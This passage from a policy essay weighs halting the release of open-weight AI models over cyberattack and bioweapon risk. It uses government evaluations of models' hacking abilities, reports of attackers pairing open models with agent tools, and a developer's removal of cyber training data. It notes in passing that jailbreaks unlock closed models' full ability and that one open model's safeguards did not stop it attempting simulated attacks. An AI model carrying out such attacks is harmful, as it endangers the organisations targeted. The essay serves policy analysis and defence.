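But lawful users lose the model while the halt lasts. Suppose the model would do $500 million of damage in total and is worth $30 million a month more to lawful users than the next best model. A six-month halt would cost them $180 million. If defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, the halt would prevent about $234 million of damage and be worth imposing. If they repair only 2 per cent, it would prevent about $57 million and would not be worth imposing. If the government also bars its citizens from using an equally capable model when one appears, lawful users would keep losing $30 million a month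 after the halt has stopped preventing damage.

Real officials would not know these figures, but they could influence some of them. They could raise the repair rate by giving defenders early access to the halted model, as Anthropic did when it gave selected partners its Mythos preview. They could also end the halt once an equally capable model is available.

The calculation is different for biological weapons. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best. The repair rate would be so low that six months of preparation would achieve little. But the harm could be enormous. If there were a one in a thousand chance each month of an attack that killed a million people, a six-month delay would save about 6,000 lives on average. That would justify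 a considerable burden on lawful users, although the government would face the same danger again when the next model arrived. The biological case is therefore the best reason to halt a model, and the one that most needs agreement between countries.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The open-weights letter claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders. Amodei rejected this as an assumption and thought the opposite at least as likely. The advocates' favourite example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week,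 faster than a hospital can adapt.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agrees with Papadatos about the short term. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, explains that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. He quotes a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. AI can help an attacker find the working exploit they need, but a defender who knows exactly which server to repair may still have to persuade someone to take it offline.

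AI is also helping defenders on a large scale. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

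Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC gave a more worrying account in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen the increase since September. The attackers combine software originally designed to test a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

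This is the clearest official evidence so far that attackers use open models, but it does not show how many attacks a halt would have prevented. The agency did not say how much open models contributed compared with illegally resold access to hosted ones, and attackers who lost one might switch to the other. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

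A model that makes old attack techniques faster or cheaper still adds marginal risk. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, and may prefer it for scanning thousands of companies for a forgotten password.

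### How capable the open models are at hacking

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the longer attacks it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months, so defenders with access to the best closed models now get less warning before models with similar abilities can be downloaded.

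Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further in some respects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded six and seven times.

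On these figures, Kimi K3 was clearly better than earlier open models but worse than the best closed ones. The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is smaller than the gap in scores, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal would need a jailbreak or illicit access to use that full ability, but can use everything Kimi K3 is capable of, since its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so one success does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

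The pause on CAISI's public reports, which began in June, was incomplete. CAISI published its part of the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, as well as a separate report on GLM-5.2. Both models are Chinese.

Closed models have continued to improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's announcement on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no planted flaw. If open models follow with the lag measured in the summer, models with similar abilities could become available to download between April and July 2027. However, AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

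### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried to reduce the danger without giving up open release. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It also trained a version with that material left in and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
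|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot in effect applied a marginal-risk test to itself, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. The full version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version performs worse than it. The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it remained nearly as good as Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of ordinary coding, according to Constantin.

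The scores also illustrate the weakness of judging each release against the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as the model Moonshot had published three months earlier. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement the full version would have brought. Moonshot could call the release safe relative to the open frontier because DeepSeek had moved that frontier. The limit stays where it is if every developer follows the same rule, but one company that ignores the rule raises the limit for all the others.

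Filtering also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, but some of the skills it removed are ones they would need to do so. Anyone with enough data and computing power can try to restore these skills. The evidence from biology that filtered models resist such retraining may not apply to hacking, which overlaps much more with ordinary programming.

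### Whether NTIA's conclusion still holds

NTIA was right not to rule out restrictions. In July 2024 the case for them was mostly about future models, but several of the warning signs NTIA wanted the government to watch for have since appeared. The lag in hacking ability has shortened, testers have seen an open model complete a simulated network attack, and a national security agency has reported that attackers use open models.

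NTIA's other conclusion, that the evidence could not justify restrictions, no longer fully holds for cyberattacks. The evidence now justifies requiring tests of the most capable open models before publication, and delaying a model that adds a serious new ability when no comparable model is about to be released. It does not justify a general ban, or an American ban on Chinese models, because nobody has shown that either would prevent many attacks. NTIA's uncertainty still applies to biological weapons, where the evidence is thinner. AISI measured only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

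Testing before publication need not take long. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before it published the weights, and it planned a gap of up to 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first gap let the British and American institutes publish their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 four days before anyone could download it. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and neither had the power to delay the release.
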